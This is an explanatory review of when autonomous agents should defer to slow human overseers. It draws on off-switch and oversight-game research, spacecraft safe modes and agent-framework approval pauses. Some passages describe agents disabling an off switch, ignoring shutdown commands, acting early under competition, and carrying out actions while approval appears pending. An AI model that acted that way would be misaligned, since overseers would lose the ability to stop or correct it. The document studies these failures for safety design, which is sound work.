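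The calculated values depend heavily on the assumed wait cost. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, asking and then taking over scored 41.9, and waiting without limit scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, waiting without limit scored about −2 × 10¹⁷. No meeting could cause a loss that large; the figure results from the researchers' assumption that wait costs grow exponentially, which they made partly to keep the mathematics simple. This assumption almost automatically makes a finite timeout look good, as the stopping rule implies.

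In the same calculations, adding a postponement raised the score only for the small meeting with the user in the office, from 41.9 to 42.05, and lowered it in the other five situations. Yet the Friday agents began with two postponements in four of the six situations. Scerri and colleagues explain that these postponements reduced uncertainty about the user's plans, which the simpler calculations left out. They call the match between the two methods almost exact only after setting those first postponements aside.

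In further tests, the researchers varied the settings and counted how often Friday planned to ask. Friday asked most often when the penalty for postponing was moderate, because the right choice was then unclear. When the penalty was low, Friday could safely postpone without asking, and when it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should not postpone. Friday also asked less often as the average reply time grew, and stopped asking once that time was long enough.

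The speaker auctions were so similar that the best plan hardly changed, so the researchers replaced the general program with three lines of code that waited a fixed time for the human team leader and then took over. In tests on records of three real auctions, the short code closed bidding with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the general program. A fixed timeout can work well if costs and reply times stay much the same from case to case.

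The agents also had effects that the model didn't include. Some users started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later listed privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

### Deadlines a few seconds away

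Friday's model divided time into steps, which works for meetings but causes problems when a decision has to come within seconds. Long steps may skip the best moment to act, and very short ones create too many situations for the computer to work through. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) presented a version that treats time as continuous. For each situation, it calculates how the value of every action changes as the deadline approaches, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value at that moment.

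In a test on a simulated fire, a human commander and six fire-engine agents had to decide which buildings to protect. The commander's decisions were better on average but took about 3 seconds, while the agents' took about half a second. The best plan was for the commander to keep the decision if more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline, and otherwise to pass it to the agents. If the agents had the decision, they should hand it to the commander only if more than 3.9 seconds remained.

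This is the clearest case for a finite timeout. A timeout is pointless when the loss from waiting grows steadily and reply times are memoryless. Neither condition holds here, because a decision loses all its value at the deadline and the commander is unlikely to finish in much less than 3 seconds.

Schurr and colleagues also dropped the office model's assumption that a person who replies is always right. Agents close to a fire may know things that a commander doesn't. If the agents expected a human decision to do harm, they could try to settle the disagreement, but this was only worthwhile if enough time was left. In one set of calculations, settling a disagreement took about 9 seconds on average. In those calculations, when the agents had made the decision, they should try to settle a disagreement only if they noticed it at least 14.8 seconds before the deadline.

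In the fire simulation, agents that followed the calculated plan saved more buildings than agents that always accepted or always rejected the human decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to settle. The researchers averaged the results of 50 runs and used a simulated commander, whose speed and accuracy they had set. The result shows that the method works when its inputs are right, but not that an agent could obtain such inputs for a real commander.

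### The agent's estimate of itself

The main weakness of all these calculations is that they require the agent to know how good its own decisions are. If the agent overestimates them, it underestimates the quality gap, so it asks less often and gives up waiting sooner.

In the shop example, the agent's choice is really worth 6, and pausing is worth 8.6 when the mean reply time is 2 hours. If the agent overestimates its choice at 9, it acts at once and the shop gets 6 instead of 8.6. If it underestimates its choice at 3, it pauses, which is still the better option. Underestimation does harm when replies are slow. With a mean reply time of 24 hours, pausing is worth only 4.2, but an agent that values its choice at 3 would still pause, and the shop would get 4.2 instead of 6.

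Such mistakes are hard to correct from experience, because an agent that acts alone often never learns what a person would have chosen. An overconfident agent asks less, so it has fewer chances to compare its choices with a person's and discover that it is overconfident. Its overseers can counter this by having it ask about a random sample of the decisions it would normally make alone.

The chance of a rare loss is even harder to estimate. In the shop example with an 8-hour reply and no pause available, acting is better if the chance of losing 500 is below 0.8%, and waiting is better if it is above. Even 300 decisions in a row without such a loss would show only that the chance is probably below about 1%, so the agent couldn't tell from that record whether to act or wait. If it can pause at a cost of 7.4, it doesn't need to know, because pausing is better than acting even if the chance of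 the loss is zero.

The other inputs can be wrong too. The reply rate falls if the agent sends more questions than the person can keep up with, as happened to Waymo's staff during the power failure. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge this, but they model each decision separately. They also assume that the agent shares the team's goals; otherwise, it might have no reason to defer to a person.

The Electric Elves team let users forbid or require particular actions in particular situations, and Friday had to obey even if it calculated that breaking the rule would be better. Some users banned rescheduling meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask them in cases such as when they were in their offices at meeting time and knew they would answer. These rules are useful where the agent's estimates are least reliable, because they don't depend on those estimates. But no user was willing or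 able to write as many as ten rules, and even ten left most of the decisions to Friday's calculations.

Developers of language models face the same choice between fixed rules and judgement. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lists checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make a model annoying and less useful. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if somebody asks for them. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, and how many people it would affect.

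Anthropic's guidance is that Claude should normally assume the operator, the business that has set it up for a task, is not taking part in the conversation live. Since the operator usually can't be there to explain an unclear instruction, Claude should work out what the operator would most plausibly want.

These instructions cover several of the model's quantities, including the burden of asking, the chance of a mistake and the size of the loss, but they don't include numbers. Anthropic describes weighing benefits against drawbacks as a judgement call. This suits Claude's wide range of tasks, because nobody could calculate the right choice for 2,800 situations in advance. But Claude must also judge how far to trust its own decision, and if it overrates itself, it will skip some questions that its user would have wanted to answer.

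## When an agent has reason to defer to a slow overseer

Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user's answer would be better than Friday's own decision. A small mathematical model called the off-switch game gives a reason for such an assumption: people know what they want, and an agent can only guess. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the model in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* that it covers any case in which an agent can leave a decision to a person. The model therefore also applies to ordinary requests for approval.

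The robot in the game wants whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether a certain action would help or do harm. It has three options:

- act at once, which gives the person no chance to object;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

### Why uncertainty favours waiting

Let U be the action's value to the person, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot considers possible. A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The three options are therefore worth:

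act at once = E[U]

switch off = 0

propose and wait = E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person blocks harmful actions and allows good ones. It is strictly better whenever the action could either help or harm, given the robot's information.

Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4. If a perfect judge decides, the judge blocks the action when it would do harm, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The gain of 4 is the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

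Waiting helps only because the person's answer depends on U. If the person approved 80% of proposals at random, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than acting. Someone who often misjudges proposals causes a milder form of the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a driverless car shouldn't offer its off switch to a toddler.

The result also assumes that the robot and the person share a goal, that the robot's beliefs about U are sound, that there is only one decision, and that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. The last assumption is doubtful when replies are slow, because other evidence may arrive first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might then disable its off switch, gather the evidence and decide alone.

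The game also assumes that the person can answer immediately and without effort. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens without that assumption and two others. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the game. In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth 1. If it proposes the bad action and the person tells it to switch off, it does better to stay on and propose the other one. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves that problem because the person can then reject an action without ending the game. Freedman and Gleave found no similarly simple remedy for the time and effort that asking takes.

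### What a late answer costs

If the delay in the example reduces the value of waiting by D, waiting is worth 8 − D, so deferring is better only when D is less than 4, the quality gap from the stopping rule. If each hour of delay reduces the value by 0.5, the agent should defer when the answer will take less than 8 hours.

A longer delay can lead an agent to switch itself off rather than act unsupervised. If help and harm were equally likely, acting would be worth −5, switching off 0 and waiting 5 − D, so the agent would switch itself off once D exceeded 5. A slow overseer therefore causes an agent to act alone only when the agent already expects the action to do more good than harm.

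The agent has to estimate D, the loss from delay, and its estimate may be biased. Suppose acting is worth 4 and D is actually 3, so waiting is worth 5. An agent that estimates D at 5 values waiting at only 3, so it acts and gets 4 instead of 5. If D is actually 5 and the agent estimates it at 3, it waits and gets 3 instead of 4.

Both mistakes lose 1 on average, but an agent that acts too soon has a one in five chance of losing 20, which the person would have prevented. An agent that waits too long loses at most 5, when the person refuses after the delay. Developers who reward an agent for finishing quickly could bias it toward acting too soon, the more dangerous mistake, by teaching it to treat an hour's wait as worse than its user considers it.

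An agent can sometimes reduce the cost by looking for the answer itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent has sent a question to a person who is often unavailable, and it can keep searching in the meantime. Another search is worthwhile if:

cost of one search < q × (η + w ÷ a)

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the penalty for getting an answer from the person, and w is the penalty for each period of waiting. The person is available in any given period with probability a, so the average wait is 1 ÷ a periods. Suppose a search carries a penalty of 1, η is 2 and w is 1. When the person is available half the time, the search is worthwhile if it has at least a 25% chance of success. When the person is available 5% of the time, a chance of about 4.5% is enough. The agent should therefore try harder to find the answer alone when the person is slow.

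### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

Even a free answer from a rational person may not be worth requesting if the agent has information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an agent that helps someone delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

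| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 on average on that computer. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2. Always asking is worth 1 on average.

The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The whole improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3. The person would have refused it because it might have been modern.

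If the agent can say in its question which code it has, the person makes the right choice every time and the average result rises to 2. The person's decision then improves the result by 0.5 for legacy code and by 2.5 for modern code, but any delay reduces that gain. The agent should ask about both if the reduction is less than 0.5, only about modern code if it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and about neither if it is larger.

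Giving the person more information doesn't always make the agent ask more often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues let the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit. The best average score rose from 1 to 4/3, but the agent had to stop asking about one type of code to achieve it. They also caution that the plan with the highest score may be undesirable, because the scores may leave out some of what the person wants.

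### Playing or asking over many steps

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extended the choice to a long series of actions. At each step the agent either plays, which means acting alone, or asks. At the same moment, the person chooses to trust the agent or to oversee it:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
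| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can't override an agent that acts without asking, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if an agent benefits from acting instead of asking at some step, doing so can't make the person worse off.

One condition is that the game is a "Markov potential game", meaning that a single function, Φ, measures how much either player gains by changing their own behaviour. The other, the "ask-burden" condition, is that the part of the person's value that Φ leaves out does not fall when the agent asks less. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking, then neither Φ nor the rest of the person's value has fallen, so their total can't have fallen.

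The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The guarantee then holds by definition, and its usefulness depends on whether the reward includes everything the person cares about. Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ at every step, the person may lose up to 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99 the limit is 400κ, so even a small mismatch could matter over a long task.

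They tested the idea with two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one in the human's role, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the model in the human's role oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. This is good evidence that agents can learn to ask selectively when training penalises both unsafe actions and unnecessary questions. We can infer little about slow oversight from these results, because the simulated human always responded within the same step.

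### When the person reacts one round late

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) added a late reaction. In its example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is partly broken, so the grasp would probably bring down the stack. The operator can't see this and thinks the chance of such a hazard is 30%. To her, the grasp is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, or 49 on average, so she would let it go ahead. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. If the robot expects her to approve anyway, it has no reason to ask, and the accident happens.

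The operator can prevent the accident if she knows that the robot asks only about hazardous grasps, because she can then infer the hazard from the question. But the robot doesn't know whether she is the kind of operator who would object. If b is the probability that she is, asking is worthwhile when 840b > 100, which means b must be above about 0.12.

Tong then supposes that the operator decides whether to oversee before she takes in the robot's question. The first time the robot asks, she trusts it as usual, and the hazardous grasp goes ahead because she takes in the question too late to stop it. After that, she knows about the hazard and stops every such grasp.

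The threshold is higher because asking lowers the robot's payoff from the first round, while the benefit starts only in the second. The condition becomes γ × b × 840 > 100, so Tong's threshold is the earlier one divided by γ. With γ at 0.9, it rises from 0.12 to 0.13.

The same reasoning extends to an operator who reacts n rounds late, if the robot keeps asking and acting in the meantime. The threshold is then 0.12 ÷ γⁿ, which is 0.34 for ten rounds. For 21 rounds it is more than 1, so asking isn't worthwhile even if the operator is certain to object. For a fast agent, γ per action should be closer to 1, so the threshold would rise more slowly with each round, but the agent would still carry out every harmful action before the operator reacted.

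The model is a limited guide to real machines, partly because Tong's robot can't decline to act. Whenever the operator trusts it, it goes ahead with a grasp it knows is dangerous. A robot that could leave the rack alone until the operator had taken in the question would avoid the first accident too.

Tong also compares late signalling with a robot that acts forever without oversight. In the warehouse, 90% of the hazardous grasps topple the stack or drop the item, so the operator would usually learn of the hazard from the first accident anyway. A late question is more useful when harm stays hidden, as in Tong's example of a coding agent that discovers that a planned change would cause login failures, but only when many people use the system at once.

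### Approval as a cost or as a fixed rule

In all these models, the agent may weigh the loss from asking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general rule that the agent defers when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

Freedman and Gleave make the best case for having an agent weigh the burden of a question before asking it. They describe a household robot that asks whether it should switch off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. Slow answers make this worse, because the robot has to wait after every question. Weighing the attention and delay lets an agent save its questions for decisions where it is uncertain and a mistake would matter.

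The main objection is that the agent does the weighing with the same judgement that the approval is meant to check. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error leaves the agent with a wrong model of what the person wants in 5% of cases. The agent then ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50. These cases lower the average by 2.5, and the game can never yield more than 2, so its average value is negative whatever the person does. Freedman and Gleave accept that faulty models are a real problem, but reply that the agents in their own examples usually fail by pausing or acting cautiously and rarely carry out the plan the person rejected.

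Competition can also make waiting riskier. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) studies agents that would each defer if alone. In its example of two rival nations, each nation's system believes the other might act without consulting anyone. Waiting could then give the rival an advantage, so both systems act early.

A fixed rule, like those that users could give Friday, avoids these problems. *New paper*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), summarises Carey's suggestion to study systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works correctly. Such a system would not need a fully correct model of human wishes.

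*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the strongest mathematical argument for deference. Its agent has five goals, with deference to people weighted highest and task success lowest. The weights are so far apart that no possible task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that in a single decision this agent always waits for the person when waiting is possible. Even a very long delay can't change that choice if it only reduces the task reward.

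Anthropic has used a simpler fixed rule in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Claude Code may read files without asking but by default needs approval before it changes code or systems. Users can give it standing permission for routine tasks, so people rather than the agent decide where the rule applies.

Fixed rules don't guarantee good results, because an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm on average, as Nayebi also proves. To rule this out, the person must stop the agent whenever stopping is better, and stopping must not itself be harmful on average. Too many requests can undermine the person's judgement, and stopping can do harm, as when a car stops in a traffic lane. A fixed rule therefore works best when the agent has a safe state to wait in.

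The size of the possible loss also matters. Suppose an agent estimates a 1% chance that an action will lose 200, asking a person first would prevent that loss, and waiting for the answer loses 3. The expected loss from acting is 2, so an agent that compares the two will act. If its estimate is right, a rule that makes it ask increases the expected loss by 1. If the true chance is 5%, the expected loss from acting is 10, and the rule reduces it by 7. The rule is better on average if the agent underestimates the chance in this way in more than one case in eight. If the possible loss were only 10, the expected loss from acting would be at most 0.5, and asking would lose more than it saved even when the agent was wrong.

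## What to do when no answer comes

Designers have to choose a machine's safe state in advance. They also have to decide beforehand what the machine does if nobody replies for much longer than expected, because it won't be able to get instructions then.

### What makes a state safe to hold

A waiting machine needs enough power to last until help comes, and it must stay at a temperature at which its parts keep working. It also has to stay where it won't drift into danger, remain able to receive instructions, and do no harm to others.

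These needs can conflict. The New Horizons probe, which flew past Pluto in 2015, had about 200 watts for everything on board. Switching nearly everything off would have saved power, but according to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007), the probe needed about 100 watts of heat from its own equipment to stay above 5 °C, and its fuel would have frozen a few degrees lower. Its two safe modes also kept the thruster heaters on, so they used as much power as a course correction.

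JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide for spacecraft designers, sets priorities for such conflicts. The craft should first protect its hardware, then its ability to receive commands, and then its ability to send data. This order makes sense because people may be able to repair a craft that has stopped transmitting, but not one that can't receive their commands. The guide also calls for a state that the craft can hold for at least two weeks.

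Before a software agent waits for an answer, it should finish or undo its current step and release any locks it holds. If it pauses halfway through moving customer records, some will be in the old system and some in the new one. If it has also locked the database, nobody else can use it.

### Safe mode, step by step

A spacecraft's safe mode is its programmed precaution for a problem to which it has no more specific response, as JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* explains. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes the usual steps:

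1. A monitoring program compares a reading, such as a voltage, with a limit. It often waits for several bad readings in a row, so that a brief disturbance doesn't set off the response.
2. The craft stops its current command sequence and switches off everything it doesn't need, including its scientific instruments.
3. It turns to a direction that keeps its temperature safe.
4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs less precise pointing but carries less data.
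5. It waits while people work out what went wrong and return it to normal operation.

Safe mode is useful against unforeseen problems because the craft can enter it without identifying the cause, but it interrupts the craft's work. When Juno entered safe mode twice during a close pass of Jupiter on 4 April 2025, its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, SatNews (2025) reported. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020) puts the average loss at 4% of normal operating time, or about two weeks a year, and estimates that better onboard diagnosis could avoid about half of these interruptions.

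New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto. Its main computer was compressing stored data while writing the flyby commands to permanent memory. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports the project manager's explanation that the two tasks together overloaded the processor. The probe switched to its backup computer, stopped its observations and radioed Earth.

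Controllers lost the probe's signal at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to Sky & Telescope (2015). Signals took about four and a half hours to arrive, so the backup computer had been transmitting for about three hours when controllers noticed the silence. Waiting for permission to switch computers would have taken the probe about nine hours.

The cause was a timing flaw in the commands people had sent. NASA found no hardware or software fault. Engineers understood the problem quickly, but the mission's leaders cancelled all observations until 7 July so that the team could prepare for the flyby. They gave up 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach. The loss was small because the probe would soon be about 100 times closer to Pluto.

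### When silence is the fault

A spacecraft in safe mode waits for help from the ground, but it may be unable to receive commands because its antenna is pointing the wrong way or its receiver has failed. Many spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer, which counts down from a preset value, usually several days, and restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the spacecraft is programmed to act as if it can no longer receive commands and try to repair the link.

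According to Morgan, the Saturn probe Cassini would first enter safe mode, point its main antenna at the Sun and wait 15 hours for a command. If none came, it would swap one part of its radio system for a spare and wait another five to seven hours. It would go on to try its other radio parts, antennas and pointing directions, then finally switch to its other main computer and start again. As soon as a command arrived, it would stop and keep the arrangement that had worked.

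Cassini's fault response for losing contact with Earth included pauses to wait for a reply. Each pause had to be longer than the round-trip signal delay, which was more than two hours at Saturn. Cassini's designers let this response repeat without limit because a spacecraft that can't receive commands gains nothing by stopping. Other fault responses eventually switch themselves off, since a false alarm could make them repeat for no reason.

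A command-loss timer can also do harm if people can't adjust it. NASA built its two STEREO spacecraft, which observe the Sun, for a two-year mission with daily contact. Their timers restarted them after 72 hours without a command, and nobody could change that limit. By 2014 each craft was about to pass behind the Sun, where it would be out of contact for more than three months and would restart every three days.

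The team tested this on STEREO-B by deliberately staying silent. The craft restarted on schedule on 1 October 2014 but sent only a weak signal, which soon faded. According to the team's reconstruction in *Saving NASA's STEREO-B* (2015), a rotation sensor had failed and was reporting a spin that didn't exist. The craft probably tried to stop this spin and so started a real one, which left its solar panels in the dark most of the time. People could have told the computer to ignore the sensor, but they lost contact first.

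Spacecraft designers commonly assume that only one fault happens at a time. On STEREO-B, a sensor failed just when the craft needed it to recover from a restart. Controllers heard from the craft again on 21 August 2016, after more than 22 months without contact (Fox, 2016, *NASA Establishes Contact With STEREO Mission*). They lost contact again that September, and NASA stopped its regular recovery attempts in 2018.

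### Manoeuvres with no safe pause

Some manoeuvres fail if the machine stops to wait. A craft that shuts down its engine while entering orbit may fly past the planet. JPL's guide therefore reverses the usual priorities during such manoeuvres and puts completing them ahead of the craft's own safety.

The Pluto flyby was another such event, because New Horizons could not turn back. For the flyby, its engineers replaced safe mode with a response that restarted the computer and rejoined the planned sequence in about seven minutes. They also scheduled each of the most important observations at least twice, more than seven minutes apart, so that one restart couldn't ruin every attempt.

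A landing on Mars leaves even less time to wait for an answer. On 18 February 2021, Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, while its signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. When controllers received the message that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the surface for about four minutes. It couldn't have waited for instructions on the way down, because it couldn't go back up and the air was too thin for its parachute to slow it enough for a safe landing.

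People chose the landing area beforehand and marked its hazards on a map made from orbital images. They also set the conditions for opening the parachute, dropping the heat shield and starting the engines. During the descent, the rover compared camera images with the map to find its position, then steered to the safest spot within reach. It chose the landing spot itself because nobody could know in advance where the wind would carry it.

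The system is justified in continuing without an answer here because stopping would also be irreversible, and almost certainly worse. That reason no longer applies once the manoeuvre is over, so the system's authority to continue without an answer should end then too.

### Undersea vehicles between contacts

Submerged vehicles communicate by sound because radio waves fade within metres in seawater. Over 10 kilometres, a question and its answer spend about 13 seconds in transit, but the low data rate is usually a bigger problem. At 1,000 bits a second, a 100-byte status report takes less than a second to send, but a one-megabyte image takes more than two hours. Echoes from the surface and the seabed can garble the signal, and the range is short, so a ship may have to stay nearby.

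Gliders don't need a ship because they can surface to use a satellite link. They also get a satellite position fix there, because their position estimates drift while they are submerged. Surfacing more often would give the pilot more control, but it interrupts the measurements and exposes the glider to ships and waves.

Between contacts, an onboard planner can adapt a survey to what the vehicle finds. Suppose a vehicle has enough battery for 120 kilometres and must survey a square 10 kilometres across. Lines one kilometre apart would use the whole battery, because the vehicle would travel 11 lines of 10 kilometres plus 10 kilometres between them. Lines two kilometres apart would take only 70 kilometres, leaving 50 for a closer look at whatever the vehicle has detected. People still set the boundaries, the depth limits and the time of return.

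Kanna Rajan, who had worked on Remote Agent, helped develop such a planner, T-REX, at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute. T-REX detected layers of suspended sediment from sensor readings and chose where to fill the vehicle's water bottles. A scientist on shore couldn't have made that choice in time, because the vehicle would have left the layer before its readings arrived.

### Aborts, and why ice changes them

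An underwater vehicle usually responds to a serious fault by surfacing. If it detects a leak, a low battery or a dive below its depth limit, it stops its mission, drops a weight and floats up. Some vehicles hold the weight with an electromagnet, which releases it even if all power is lost. At the surface, the vehicle can signal for help and wait for a ship.

Under an ice shelf, the same response traps the vehicle. It floats up against ice that may be hundreds of metres thick, where it cannot signal a satellite or be reached by ship. It could instead return to open water, but that requires power, propulsion and navigation, any of which the fault may have disabled.

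The British vehicle Autosub2 disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbul ice shelf in February 2005, after one successful mission there. An inquiry couldn't establish the cause but considered an unintended abort or a loss of power most likely. In open water the vehicle would probably have survived either one by floating to the surface.

In 2022, the University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres over 27 days beneath the Dotson ice shelf, also in Antarctica. When the researchers returned in January 2024, Ran completed one dive under the ice but didn't come back to the agreed meeting point after the next. The cause is still unknown, and without the vehicle or its data it may never be known.

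Engineers can estimate the risk of such a loss before they send a vehicle under ice. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor did so in 2010 for Autosub3, the successor to Autosub2. It had never been lost, so its record contained no losses to count, but it did contain 63 faults and incidents. They asked eight experts how likely each one would have been to cause a loss in different conditions, such as open water or under an ice shelf. They then estimated the chance of surviving a journey of distance x:

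S(x) = Π (1 − pᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the experts' probability that fault i would cause a loss, and nᵢ is the number of past missions that reached the distance at which it occurred. Π multiplies the terms for all the faults up to distance x. Suppose a fault occurred after 50 kilometres, 20 missions had travelled at least that far, and the experts gave the fault a 40% chance of causing a loss. That fault multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.98. Ten such faults would reduce the chance of survival to about 82%.

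The method also shows the value of a trial run in open water. Suppose the estimated chance of survival is 90% over 20 kilometres, 82% over 100 and 81% over 120. A vehicle sent straight under the ice for 100 kilometres has an 18% chance of being lost. If it first completes 20 kilometres in open water, where people can recover it, the chance of losing it over the next 100 kilometres under the ice falls to 1 − 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 10%, because many faults appear early.

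These estimates depend on experts judging events that had not happened, and the record of past faults leaves out any weakness that has yet to appear. The estimates are still more useful than a count of losses, which would have put Autosub3's risk at zero. In 2009 the vehicle completed six missions under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier, which is consistent with a low risk but can't confirm a particular figure.

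### Four treatments of an unanswered request

A software agent that gets no answer usually has a simpler problem, since it can often leave the action undone. Its developers still have to choose what happens to the request. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) studies the programs that run a language model's tools and ask people for approval. It compares three ways to handle an unanswered request: refuse it after a timeout, wait without limit, or send one reminder and keep waiting. A fourth is to proceed after a timeout.

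Suppose an agent asks a shop owner at 11 p.m. for permission to order stock. The request times out or triggers a reminder after an hour, and the owner reads it at 7 a.m.

| Treatment | At midnight | At 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse after a timeout | The agent drops the order | The owner has to start the order again |
| Wait without limit | The request stays open | The owner can approve or refuse |
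| Remind once and keep waiting | The owner gets a second message | The owner can approve or refuse |
| Proceed after a timeout | The agent places the order | The owner can only review it, or try to cancel |

Joshi tested ten other programs by hand and saw how five of them handled unanswered requests. Four of those five waited indefinitely. Joshi did not record the programs' versions, so this is only a rough guide to common practice.

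Waiting indefinitely preserves the person's choice, but one forgotten request can hold up a whole task. A reminder is usually worth sending, since it takes only one message and may reach someone who missed the first. If the person is asleep or the link is down, a reminder won't help, but the agent could copy Cassini and try another route, such as a different channel or a second person with the authority to decide.

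Refusing after a timeout is better when the agent has other work to do, or when an open request would block other people. The agent should then record that nobody answered, not that a person said no. Otherwise it may abandon a plan nobody objected to. Joshi's rule is that every refusal must include its source, such as a person, a fixed rule or the absence of anyone to ask.

Joshi recommends immediately refusing permission requests from scheduled tasks that start with nobody present. This avoids a pointless wait, but people have to grant the necessary permissions beforehand, or the task will fail every time it runs.

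Proceeding is the hardest option to defend, because it treats silence as consent. It can be reasonable if people have chosen it in advance for that kind of action, waiting would do more harm than a likely mistake, and they can undo the result. For example, an agent could move old log files to another disk when a server is about to run out of space, but it shouldn't delete them. The timeout must also be longer than people usually take to answer. The five-minute limit in Electric Elves was often too short. An agent should take an irreversible action without an answer only if doing nothing would also be irreversible and probably worse, as in a Mars landing.

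### When a software pause does not stop the action

All four treatments assume that a pause stops the action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested this in six widely used frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI requests human review only after an action. In each of the other five, an action could take effect while the agent appeared to be waiting for approval.

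An agent can work on several branches of a task at once, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. Suppose an agent requests approval for a refund and, in the same step, sends the customer an email confirming it. The email goes out while the person is still considering the refund, and rejecting the refund can't unsend the email.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to test how the arrangement of a task affects which actions take effect while an approval is pending. All 577 actions that were in the same step as the approval request but on another branch took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 actions placed after the approval did. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by requiring a separate approval before each risky action.

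Khan then had four language models plan tasks for a LangGraph program that placed the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The differences came from how the models tended to request actions. Whenever a model requested the risky action together with another one, the framework carried out the risky action during the pause. A faster human reply wouldn't have helped, because the action took effect before the program returned control to anyone who could decide.

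The overall rate of 18% is too high to apply to ordinary use because Khan chose three tasks likely to trigger the fault. In customer service tasks from an outside benchmark, two models mostly carried out risky actions one at a time. None of the 71 groups of actions that needed approval also contained a harmless lookup, the combination that had triggered the fault in the other tests. But GPT-4o combined two risky actions in 9 of its 52 groups, so developers can't rely on the models' habits for protection.

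Khan accepts that some of this behaviour may be deliberate. A framework's designers could argue that nobody asked them to hold the other branch. But LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole task, and a person who clicks "reject" will reasonably expect that nothing has happened yet.

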